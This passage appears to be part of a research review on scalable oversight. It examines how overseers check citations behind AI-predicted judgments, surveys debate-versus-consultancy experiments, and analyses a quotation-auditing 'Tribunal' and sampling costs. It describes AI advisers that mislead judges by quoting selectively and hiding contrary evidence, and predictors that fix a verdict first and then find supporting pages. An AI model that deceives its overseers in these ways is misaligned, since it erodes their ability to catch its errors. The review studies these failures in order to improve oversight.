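Participants in the newer study accepted an average of 36% of wrong predictions, while those in the study by Si and colleagues accepted 57% of wrong verdicts even with the passages. These rates are hard to compare because the newer study let participants choose to "do more research", while the older one made them answer *true* or *false*. Declining a wrong prediction is easier than replacing it with the right answer. Participants in the newer study also declined about a quarter of the correct predictions. Since half of all the predictions were wrong, about a third of those they accepted were wrong.

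Here too, people who trusted the system more said they used the evidence less. They were also more likely to follow its advice. Trust was again not experimentally assigned, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

People can also read the evidence and still evaluate it poorly. The documents had no named sources, so participants looked for other signs of quality, and some treated statistics as a reason to believe a document.

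### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a possible explanation for much of this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is partly a choice. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or simply accept it, and she chooses whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the original task, she has no reason to check it.

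They tested this with mazes that each had four exits, and the participant had to say which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the mistake.

In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. When they saw only the AI's suggestion, people relied on wrong answers more in medium mazes than in easy ones, because checking took more work. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which are slow to solve alone but fairly quick to check by following the highlighted line.

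In later experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check and also fell when people earned more for correct answers. The explanations ranged from written directions such as "left, up, right, up" to a highlighted path that turned blue after it crossed a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues do not reduce their account to one formula, but a simple version is useful here. Let *e* be the chance that the verdict is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *B* the benefit of avoiding it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if:

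*e* × *d* × *B* > *c*

Suppose an overseer would spend an hour to avoid acting on a wrong verdict about the jet engine. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the verdict is wrong and, if it is, a 50% chance that the cited evidence would reveal the error. Checking the evidence is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes of her time. It is worthwhile if she has to read three short passages, which takes one minute, but not if she has to search three long pages, which takes six.

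If the predictor improves and *e* falls to 1%, the same check is worth only 18 seconds. The overseer can then sensibly stop checking, unless the predictor's rare mistakes are very harmful. If citations make the verdict seem more reliable, she will also have a lower estimate of *e* and less reason to open them. This may not happen in practice, since people in Kim and colleagues' study became more confident when they had sources but also spent longer on each question.

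### Cheaper checks

A citation should help an overseer most if it leads directly to the relevant text. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested this by having people check AI-generated answers about documents. Some had the full PDF, some had a tool that retrieved relevant passages, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well. People with the explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes, especially on long answers.

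These studies suggest that a cited verdict should show the exact passage next to the statement it supports, with enough surrounding text to reveal a misleading quotation. Each statement should have its own citation, so that the overseer doesn't have to open several pages to find the relevant one. A developer could also rerun the predictor with each passage removed in turn and mark the passages whose removal changes the verdict, so that the overseer can check those first. None of these studies tested marking passages this way.

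The time that checks take varies a great deal:

| Material | Time |
|---|---|
| A quiz question with a wrong AI answer, without sources | 0.9 minutes |
| The same with three links | 1.4 minutes |
| A claim with GPT-3.5's explanation | 1.0 minutes |
| A claim with ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 2.5 minutes |
| A claim with the explanation and the paragraphs | 2.7 minutes |

The first two rows come from Kim and colleagues, and the others from Si and colleagues. The times in the first two rows are averages that include people who never clicked. If the extra half-minute came entirely from the 28% who clicked, they spent about 1.8 minutes each opening the links.

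These times are manageable for a verdict with three citations, but not for a long report. At 1.8 minutes each, checking the 111 supported citations in the average Gemini report that Du and colleagues tested would take more than three hours, while an expert might spend one hour on the whole report.

Exact passages also make only some errors easier to find. In the invented verdict on the jet engine, they would help a reader spot the wrong sum in seconds, but not the House vote that the verdict doesn't cite. In the formula, a better format lowers *c* but leaves *d* at zero for an omission that nothing in the cited text points to. A maze is different because a path through a wall proves the answer wrong. Experiments in which judges see only selected quotations are a better guide to omissions.

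### From crowd workers to overseers

Ding, Kim, Si, Warren, Vasconcelos and their colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, who did short tasks for a few dollars and had little to lose if they were wrong. A trained overseer would usually know more about the subject, have more time and be responsible for the result. If the cost-benefit account is right, she would check sources more often, so the low click rates on Google are weak evidence of how she would behave.

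Training would not necessarily remove overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put the error rate in medical diagnosis at 10–15% and attribute three quarters of these errors to cognitive factors. Warren and colleagues expect that experts may use explanations differently from crowd workers, but they did not test any experts.

The overseer's task is also harder. The claims in these experiments had definite answers, and Si and colleagues chose ones that a few sentences from Wikipedia could settle. A slow judgment may depend on dozens of documents and on how to weigh them. An explanation of such a judgment would be long, and in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people overrelied on explanations more when answers were long. Errors would probably also be rarer. The AI was wrong in half of the cases that Kim and Warren and their colleagues used, which gave people who noticed good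 reason to stay alert.

The general patterns seem more likely to carry over than the percentages. Experts probably also prefer reading the relevant passage to searching long pages, and fluent explanations probably mislead them sometimes too. But the figure of 43% of errors caught, for example, depends on GPT-3.5's mistakes, the particular claims tested and the sixteen crowd workers who took part.

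All of the experiments that measured accuracy compared people's answers with the truth, but an overseer of a predicted slow judgment needs to know whether she would reach the predicted conclusion after doing the research. To test this, researchers could show her the prediction and its citations and record whether she accepts it. She would then do the full research, ideally without further access to the prediction, and see whether she had been right to accept it. Another group would have to do the research without ever seeing the prediction, because reading it first could influence the conclusion. Ought estimated in 2018 that a judgment takes up to five hours, so a study with 200 judgments would take up to 1,000 hours of participants' time.

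## Experiments with checked quotations: what an accurate but selective record shows

A program can check a quotation by searching for its exact words in the source. This catches fabricated quotations and saves the overseer some work, but whoever picks the quotations can still leave out the ones that count against the verdict. In the invented verdict on the jet engine, the predictor cited an editorial against the engine, and could have quoted it exactly, but left out the roll call showing 231 votes to keep the engine.

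Several experiments recreate this problem with a judge who can't see the source and must decide from quotations someone else selected. They are the best evidence on completeness because software has already ruled out fake quotations.

### What software can confirm

Suppose a news report said, "No one wants this engine. So its critics claimed, hours before 231 House members voted to keep it." A predictor could quote the first sentence as evidence for Zaccaria's statement. A program would accept the quotation because it is exact and forms a complete sentence, but the next sentence reverses its meaning.

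A genuine quotation can also be unrelated to the claim it is used to judge. Pavlíček and colleagues built a fact-checking procedure in which a quotation passes if it appears in the cited passage as one unbroken stretch of at least two words and eight characters. One claim they tested with the relevant evidence withheld was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage written for an unrelated claim mentioned "a prank website called React 365". The model that proposed evidence was called twice, and both times it quoted this phrase as refuting the claim. In a third call, the same model accepted the quotation, and the procedure returned *refuted*.

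Showing the reader the surrounding text would expose the first problem, and labelling each passage with its subject would expose the second, but neither would reveal a roll call on a page the predictor didn't quote.

### Selection without any argument

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, measured how far selection alone can mislead. They used English exams for Chinese students, in which each question about a passage has four possible answers. A program picked the one sentence from the passage that best supported a particular answer, adding no words of its own, and people then answered the question from that sentence alone.

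When the program quoted one genuine sentence in support of a wrong answer, people chose that answer 31.1% of the time, roughly double the 15.8% when they saw no sentence. For right answers, which were much easier to support, the rate rose from 52.5% to 74.6%.

Perez and colleagues also showed people the sentences picked for all four answers together. With the best selection methods, people read about three sentences instead of eighteen and answered 73.2% of questions correctly, compared with 82.3% when they read the full passage. But readers did just as well (73.5%) when a person picked the same share of sentences without favouring any answer. On this task, competing selectors were no better than one impartial selector. An overseer can't easily tell whether a predictor is impartial, which is the main reason to consider giving it an opponent.

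### One adviser or two opponents

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let people argue as well as quote. Their questions were about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. The correct answer is therefore a judgment that all the careful readers agreed on, and the judge has to work it out from a small part of the text.

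The judge saw the question and two possible answers but not the story. In the single-adviser condition, called consultancy, one person who had the story argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In a debate, two people who had the story argued for opposite answers. The website highlighted exact quotations in yellow so judges knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. Most of the 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team.

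*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the advisers and debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a separate call to the same model chose the most persuasive. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judges were instructed to trust only the verified ones. The judges were either 21 people or GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story.

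| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No help | One adviser | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In three of the four comparisons, adding an opponent raised accuracy by at least ten points. Accuracy with debate was also fairly close to accuracy with the full story. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% with the full text, and Michael and colleagues estimate that careful human readers would score about the same.

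The exception is the comparison with GPT-4, which was bad at misleading judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its misleading arguments were clumsy enough to recognize. The human advisers misled judges more often, in 40% of the cases in which they argued for the wrong answer.

A later experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used real disputes. People assessed claims about COVID-19, on which many already had opinions. After a debate between AI systems, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was again about ten points, although accuracy was much lower than in the experiments with stories. The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not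 they were right.

### How a selective record misleads

In the human sessions, judges made more mistakes with a single adviser than with two debaters, even though the single adviser showed them more genuine evidence. Single advisers revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, while the two debaters together revealed 3.5%, so the single advisers did not mislead judges by quoting too little.

Both research teams read the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of mistakes with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found the same in 74% of mistakes with a single AI adviser. These advisers quoted passages that made their answer plausible and avoided those that would prove it wrong. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when the adviser produced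 none, they couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed.

An overseer has the same difficulty when a predictor cites three pages in favour of its verdict and none against. She can ask for opposing evidence, but an empty reply would be hard to interpret. In Khan and colleagues' debates, letting human judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy.

Mistakes in debates had other causes. In 67% of the mistakes that Khan and colleagues examined, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly. Often the story contained a sentence that settled the question, but the debater never used it. Human debaters made a similar mistake in 46% of the cases that Michael and colleagues examined, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. Some judges also stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other.

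The arguments around the quotations also contributed to the judge's errors. When Khan and colleagues let the models present only quotations, the GPT-4-Turbo judge did better than when it saw quotations and arguments together. It did worst with arguments alone. A cited verdict combines quotations and arguments, which is another reason for an overseer to read the evidence first.

The gap between the two formats widened when Khan and colleagues selected more strongly for arguments that a judge would find convincing, as accuracy rose in debates and fell with single advisers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a related pattern in models trained on the same kind of stories. Training debaters to win improved the judge's accuracy. With a single adviser, training increased how often the judge sided with it from 36% to 50% of cases, although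 most of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first.

### A predictor is not an assigned adviser

These comparisons probably exaggerate how much an opponent would help an overseer. The researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, while a useful predictor should be right far more often.

A rough calculation from Michael and colleagues' results with human advisers shows how much judges' accuracy depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Judges were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the adviser defended the wrong answer. If the two assignments were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser defended the right answer. With an adviser who is wrong in one case out of ten, their overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%, which is no worse than the 84% they achieved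 in debates. Accepting everything the adviser said would raise their accuracy to 90%, but they would catch none of the adviser's errors.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the overseer's position by letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. All the judges were language models, and most were weaker than the advisers. The adviser was equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges became much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. An honest mistake, supported by the evidence that led to it, may therefore be as convincing as a deliberate deception.

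Kenton and colleagues found that debate with assigned answers beat the single adviser on all nine tasks they tested, though they caution that an adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. On the three tasks where only the debaters had the text, debate also beat having the judge answer without help, but it did not beat letting the judge read the text. On most of the other tasks, where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over answering without help. This suggests that debate with quotations mainly helps judges who lack information, and that it is much less certain to help judges who have the information but reason less well than the debaters.

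### Quotations, an auditor and a certificate

The procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues built doesn't ask a judge to weigh a whole debate. Their paper, dated November 2026, calls it a Tribunal and describes these steps:

1. Two roles, the advocate and the challenger, read the claim and a packet of passages. Each proposes findings, which consist of quotations and a statement that they support or refute the claim.
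2. Code checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the quotations with the passages, but doesn't know which role proposed them or what they were meant to prove. It decides whether they show the claim to be true, false or neither.
4. Code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposed one and no further rule blocks it.
5. Code derives the verdict. If the admitted findings all support the claim, the verdict is *supported*, and if they all contradict it, the verdict is *refuted*. If there are findings on both sides, the verdict is *conflicting evidence*.

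A verdict with its admitted quotations is called a certificate. If the auditor's reading leaves no admitted finding, the procedure abstains.

Hiding the purpose of a quotation makes it harder for the auditor to simply agree with the proposer. The auditor also sees the full passage, so it can catch a quotation whose context reverses its meaning. But the auditor is itself a language model, so this step, unlike the code check, depends on a model reading the passage correctly.

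Pavlíček and colleagues ran six combinations of models on 300 real-world claims. They also tested a replacement rule that uses the certificate's verdict when there is one and otherwise keeps a single judge's verdict. This judge is the model that filled the advocate's role, reading the same packet once.

| Proposing models | Auditor | Certificates | Correct certificates | Judge alone, correct of 300 | With replacement | Correct verdicts overturned |
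|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 166 | 78% | 186 | 195 | 7 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 149 | 79% | 186 | 197 | 7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 153 | 79% | 156 | 176 | 8 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 156 | 81% | 156 | 186 | 7 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 168 | 77% | 156 | 177 | 6 |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron 30B | Gemma 31B | 166 | 77% | 156 | 176 | 8 |

Replacement improved every judge by 3 to 10 percentage points, but it also overturned four to five of every hundred verdicts that the judge had got right. The largest gain only brought the 27B judge up to the 186 correct verdicts that the 9B judge reached alone.

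The procedure abstained on 44% to 49% of the claims, although the packets contained decisive evidence for about seven in ten claims. Usually this was because the auditor judged that the quotations did not show whether the claim was true or false, but sometimes a rule blocked a finding. For example, one claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and three passages put the share at 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. In one run, both proposers quoted these figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim, but the code rejected the finding because the claim did not specify a period. All six combinations abstained on this claim, while single judges from three of the models refuted it.

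A certificate with the right verdict may still contain bad evidence. In an earlier test on 100 claims with web pages as evidence, replacement corrected three of the judge's verdicts. The researchers read those three certificates and found that two relied on faulty reasoning. They did not have people assess the certificates in the main experiment, so the 77% to 81% is an upper limit on the share that were right for a good reason.

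### Should a verdict have to include opposing evidence?

The main argument for requiring an opponent is that most of the errors with single advisers involved evidence the adviser had kept back. An opponent with the same text has a reason to quote that evidence, and the judge doesn't have to know what to ask for. In the jet engine example, the predictor had the roll call in its packet, so an opponent could have shown it to the overseer.

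#### Cost

Adding an opponent may save the reader time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human debates were 68% as long as sessions with a single adviser, and judges needed an average of 2.7 rounds instead of four.

In the main experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 9B judge used about 3,800 tokens per claim when working alone and about 21,000 with replacement. Asking the same judge five times with the passages in different orders and taking the majority verdict used about 18,700 tokens per claim and was right on 196 claims, one more than replacement. The extra roles therefore did not improve accuracy more than repetition did. They do leave a record of quotations that the overseer can check, but no one has yet tested whether that record helps her.

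Searching for evidence makes the procedure use much more computation. In the earlier test with web pages, replacement used 25 times as many tokens as the judge alone and raised the number of correct verdicts from 39 to 42 out of 100, a gain that could be due to chance.

#### False balance

If a verdict must always include opposing evidence, a weak objection can make a settled question look open. This probably partly explains why Kenton and colleagues' judges became slightly worse at accepting right answers when there was an opponent. Readers in Si and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem when they saw one explanation for each side. Pavlíček and colleagues cite DebateCV, a system in which two models argue about a claim before a moderator. Without special training, the moderator tended to return neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive.

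To avoid this, the Tribunal tells both roles never to manufacture an opposing position, but it then reported too few conflicts. Only 2 of its 958 certificates had the verdict *conflicting evidence*, and it missed all 45 claims for which that was the correct label. The 9B judge got seven of them right. Assigning a challenger therefore didn't guarantee that the final record contained both sides.

Requiring the predictor to search for opposing evidence seems safer than requiring it to present some. If it found nothing significant, it could report that and include the strongest passage it had rejected, so the overseer could judge for herself how weak that passage was.

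#### Shared errors

An opponent helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the predictor. One might hope to avoid this by using a model from a different family, such as Google's Gemma to check Alibaba's Qwen. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this using a measure of how often two systems are right and wrong on the same claims:

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the share of claims on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If two systems are each right 80% of the time, the share expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the observed share is 0.84, κ is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. A κ of zero means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of one means they fall on exactly the same claims.

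| Pair of judges | κ | Same wrong verdict when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 | 65 of 88 |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | 0.51 | 62 of 88 |
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | 0.78 | 115 of 124 |

The two larger models came from different companies but made the most similar errors. Replacing the 27B Qwen auditor with Gemma did not reduce the share of wrong certificates that fell on claims the Qwen judge had also got wrong (32 of 59 with Gemma, 24 of 52 with Qwen).

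How readily the auditor reached a decision mattered more. The gain from replacement was largest when a 9B auditor, which accepted evidence fairly easily, checked proposals from the more hesitant 27B model. Changing the proposing models altered the correctness of only 8% to 10% of verdicts, about as many as changing the order of the passages did. The results come from six combinations of small models with reasoning switched off, so they are weak evidence about frontier systems. They suggest that a developer should choose an auditor by measuring its errors on similar claims rather than by its brand.

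Two opponents can also share a gap in their evidence. In the experiments with stories, both debaters had the complete text, which Khan and colleagues put at about 8,000 tokens, so either could have quoted any relevant sentence. A predictor searching the open web reads only a few of the available passages. If its search missed the roll call, an opponent given the same passages could not quote it either. The opponent would have to run its own search for evidence against the verdict, and the developer would have to pay for it.

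## Reasoning about audits: what checking citations can establish about a predicted slow judgment

An overseer who opens the citations behind a predicted slow judgment hopes to conclude that the person in question would reach the same verdict after doing the research. That conclusion relies on up to four premises:

- Support: the cited sources say what the predictor claims they say.
- Completeness: they include whatever would count against the verdict.
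- Evidence dependence: the predictor reached its verdict because of them.
- Match: the person would find much the same evidence and weigh it in the same way.

Reading the cited pages mainly tests whether they support the statements that cite them. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-produced research results, where a passing check verifies the item checked and not the author's wider claim.

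### When a premise is false

In the invented jet engine verdict, the citation for the $3 billion figure fails. The prediction that a careful Rhode Island voter would accept Zaccaria's statement may still be right, because the voter might read the figure loosely. A bad citation removes a reason to believe the prediction, but it isn't evidence for the opposite.

If the citations are incomplete, checking them can do harm. The predictor left out the roll call with 231 votes for the engine, so every page the overseer reads about the opposition supports the same conclusion, and she becomes more confident. The voter would probably find the roll call in an afternoon of research and might decide that "no one wants" is false.

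Suppose the predictor lacks evidence dependence and returns *supported* whenever a candidate accuses an opponent of wasting money on weapons, then looks for pages that fit. It may be right about the jet engine and cite accurate pages. When a candidate makes a false accusation about a tank the following week, the predictor will return *supported* again, probably with pages that look just as good.

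Match depends on the person as well as the documents. Another sample statement in the 2018 report by Evans and colleagues came from Rob Portman, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Ohio, who linked the state's job losses to the federal stimulus package of 2009. PolitiFact checked two versions of this claim within three months:

| | July 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost since the stimulus, according to Portman | 150,000 | Over 100,000 |
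| Jobs lost, according to the survey of employers | 127,900 | 149,200 |
| Treatment of the suggestion that the stimulus had failed | Counted against him, because Ohio had begun to gain jobs | Left to historians and economists |
| Rating | Half True | True |

Naymik (2010) wrote the first check, *Rob Portman says Ohio lost 150,000 jobs*, and Koff (2010) wrote the second, *Portman uses new and improved job-loss number to criticize stimulus*. The ratings might have differed even if one person had written both, because only the second number was accurate. But a predictor with all the job figures would still have had to guess whether the checker would hold Portman responsible for what he implied.

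PolitiFact also has rules that voters don't have to follow. It places the burden of proof on the speaker, and a panel of at least three editors decides the rating. According to an account published by the American Press Institute, the editors vote and sometimes disagree, for example between Half True and Mostly True. A citation to a defense bill or a jobs survey doesn't show how the editors will vote.

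Reading the cited evidence may not be enough for an overseer to check match, even when the predicted judgment is her own. The cited pages can give her the information she was missing, but she is forming an opinion in ten minutes about something she would otherwise consider for hours, so she may still miss conclusions she would reach with more thought.

### Does it matter what caused the verdict?

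If the overseer has confirmed every statement, and an opponent that ran its own search has found nothing important missing, she can weigh the evidence herself, and it makes no difference whether the predictor used it. The Gates transcript is a good reason to believe that Gates opposed the engine, even though the predictor already had this information and added the transcript afterwards. Similarly, a valid proof establishes a theorem even if its author first believed the theorem on a hunch.

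This argument is sound, but it relies on completeness, which the overseer can rarely confirm. If the predictor chose its verdict first and then searched for pages that agreed, the pages it selected are likely to be one-sided. Even for a single verdict, then, how the predictor reached it is a clue to what may be missing, but only a clue, because a predictor can also read just one side of a dispute and base its verdict faithfully on that.

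The case for evidence dependence is stronger when an overseer wants to check fifty verdicts and rely on a thousand. If the fifty were a random sample and she knew the right answers, their error rate would be a fair estimate for the rest, whatever had caused the verdicts. But a citation check shows her whether the pages support the statements, not whether the verdicts are right. The result helps her estimate the error rate only if verdicts tend to be wrong when their evidence is bad.

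In an example with invented figures, a predictor answers from memory and then finds supporting pages for 95% of its statements, about old and new claims alike. It is right about 90% of the old claims, which its training data covered, and 60% of the new ones. A citation check gives both groups the same score, so the overseer gets no warning that the predictor is much less reliable on new claims. If its verdicts depended on the evidence, the predictor would more often abstain or give visibly few citations when a new claim had few relevant pages.

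Evidence dependence isn't enough for trust either, because a predictor that relies on its sources will also rely on false ones. It is still worth testing separately from accuracy. In the deletion experiments, two versions of the same model had nearly equal accuracy but very different sensitivity to missing evidence. A developer can run these tests on a few hundred cases for each new version of the predictor and publish the results. The overseer would then need to check only support and completeness for the verdicts she cares about most.

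### Patterns learned from fast judgments

Slow judgments take a long time to collect, so a developer may train a predictor mostly on fast ones. Ought describes quick judgments as noisy labels for slow judgments. Random noise largely averages out over many people, but a shared bias does not. If people given 30 seconds tend to believe any accusation that includes a precise sum of money, the predictor can learn to predict belief whenever an accusation includes a dollar figure. It might then forecast *supported* for Zaccaria's statement because of the "$3 billion", and no citation would reveal this.

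The 2018 project shows how well a predictor can do without any evidence. Evans and colleagues hid most of the slow judgments during training, leaving about 3% of question-user pairs with one. The best algorithm on Politifact never read the statements, yet its error rose only from 0.123 to 0.127, which was still better than always guessing 50%. A program could have attached accurate citations to all of the algorithm's forecasts, but those citations could not have influenced the forecasts.

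The small loss of accuracy may not carry over to slower judgments, because fast and slow judgments in that dataset were too similar. A better test would score the predictor separately on questions where people changed their minds after research. A predictor that had only learned to imitate fast judgments would do badly on those questions.

Some patterns of this kind are legitimate. If the Rhode Island voter tends to believe Republican candidates even after an afternoon of research, a good forecast should take that into account. The predictor could then cite her earlier judgments, which are the relevant evidence, alongside the documents about the engine.

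### Correct predictions of mistaken judgments

Suppose the voter would rely on the newspaper editorial and never see the roll call. The correct forecast of the voter's verdict is then *supported*, but an overseer who finds the roll call will probably reject it. If the predictor had ignored the voter and reported what the evidence shows, its answer would have passed the check but been a wrong forecast.

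A correct forecast of a reasonable judgment can also look wrong when checked against later evidence. By October 2010, the employer survey showed that Ohio had lost 149,200 jobs since the stimulus, almost exactly the 150,000 that Portman had claimed in June. Someone who checked a forecast of *Half True* against the October figures might have called it too harsh. But PolitiFact bases its ratings on the information available when the speaker made the statement, and Koff confirmed that the earlier rating stood.

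A predictor could avoid some of this confusion by giving two answers, one for what the evidence shows and one for what the person would conclude, and explaining any difference. The overseer could check the first answer against documents, but would need information about what people like this voter read and how they reason to check the second. Evans and colleagues suggest recording the web searches people make while they deliberate, which would help a predictor learn which pages they are likely to find.

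If the overseer is forecasting her own judgment, the check can correct the mistake. Once she has seen the roll call, she will no longer reach the conclusion she would have reached without it. She would presumably prefer the corrected judgment, so it is more useful to predict what she would conclude after research that included the pages the predictor found.

### How many claims should an overseer check?

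The audit of Google's AI Overviews found that 11% of claims lacked support. If claims in other reports lacked support at the same rate, and errors were independent, a ten-claim report would have a 31% chance (0.89¹⁰) of having support for every claim. An auditor who checked 26 random claims would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.89²⁶) of finding at least one without support.

The overseer would learn little from finding one bad claim in 26 if she already expected a rate of 11%. She would learn more from finding none, because that would be unlikely if the true rate were 11% or higher. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, she would need to check 299 claims and find no bad ones.

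But errors are probably not independent. A misread page can cause several errors in the same report, and some topics are harder than others. The AI Overviews contained about 13 claims on average. If each had contained 13 claims and errors were independent, only 22% would have had every claim supported, but 42% did. Variation in length explains part of the difference, since short overviews are more likely to be free of errors, but clustering of errors probably explains some of it too.

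Suppose unsupported claims are clustered, so that 78% of reports have none and half of the claims in the other 22% are unsupported. The overall rate is still 11%.

| Event | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims in a report have support | 31% | 78% |
| 26 checks in one long report find a bad claim | 95% | 22% |
| 26 checks, one in each of 26 reports, find a bad claim | 95% | 95% |
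| A second claim in a report is bad, given that the first was | 11% | 50% |

To estimate a predictor's overall error rate, an overseer should therefore spread her checks over many reports. If she only wants to know whether one report is sound, clustering helps her, because five good claims in a row would then lower the chance that the report is bad from 22% to about 1%.

Random checking also gives every claim equal weight, although a verdict may depend on a single one. In a report with 111 citations, 26 random checks have only a 23% chance of including the decisive citation. An overseer assessing one verdict should start with the claims that would change her mind if they were false.

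### When is a citation check cheaper than the research?

Whether checking is worthwhile can depend on the time per claim, which varies widely between studies. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid people to judge the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Participants rated about 25 sentences per hour on their own and about 15 per hour when they also had search results and quotations chosen by an AI system. The second group was slower at least partly because its sentences were harder.

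| Basis for the estimate | Minutes per claim | Ten claims | 26 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening links for a quiz question (Kim and colleagues) | 1.8 | 18 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Researching a sentence without AI help (Jain and colleagues) | 2.4 | 24 minutes | 1 hour |
| Judging a harder sentence with search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 4.1 | 41 minutes | 1¾ hours |
| Tracing a sentence from a research report (Hirsch and colleagues) | 10 | 1⅔ hours | 4⅓ hours |

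If the slow judgment takes five hours, that leaves time for ten checks at any of these speeds, but 26 careful checks would use up most of the time saved. If it takes 20 minutes, ten checks would take about as long as the research or longer. Checking citations therefore saves time mainly when the judgment is very slow and the verdict depends on only a few claims.

### Checking citations or collecting slow judgments

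An overseer could instead pick some predictions at random, have the people in question do the full research, and count how often the predictions match. This measures what she wants to know without relying on any of the four premises, and it works even if the predictor gives no citations. The main drawback is the cost. The table shows how many judgments she would need if every prediction matched:

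| Error rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Slow judgments | Hours, at five each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 145 |
| 5% | 59 | 295 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 |

Some mismatches are likely, and they make the result less precise. If 10 of 100 predictions failed to match, the true error rate could plausibly be between 5% and 18%. The same person might also reach a different conclusion on another day, so some people should judge the same question twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether a mismatch came from a bad prediction or an unstable judgment.

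For a predictor in heavy use, a sample of slow judgments can still take less time than checking the citations in every verdict. Checking ten claims at 1.8 minutes each takes 18 minutes per verdict, so the 295 hours needed for 59 slow judgments would cover checks on about 980 verdicts. If the predictor returns 10,000 verdicts, the sample takes less than two minutes per verdict.

However, a sample can't show which of the remaining verdicts are wrong, and its error rate may not apply to new kinds of questions. A citation check can stop an overseer from acting on a particular bad verdict. She has reason to use both, sampling to estimate how far to trust the predictor in general and checking citations only for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

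The people who supply the slow judgments should not see the prediction first. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the answers were usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, they had become more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73–74%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

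Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time. Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random, so the study can't show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing the answer and how much from misleading web pages. Hiding the prediction takes no extra work and rules out the first cause.

Pay in the study was $17.50 per question, or about $52.50 an hour. At that rate, 59 five-hour judgments would cost about $15,500.

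The overseer can make a sample more useful by including extra cases where the predictor has low confidence. Jain and colleagues ran their AI system 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the system was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The overseer would also have to include some high-confidence predictions, because those can be wrong too.

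### Claim-level auditability

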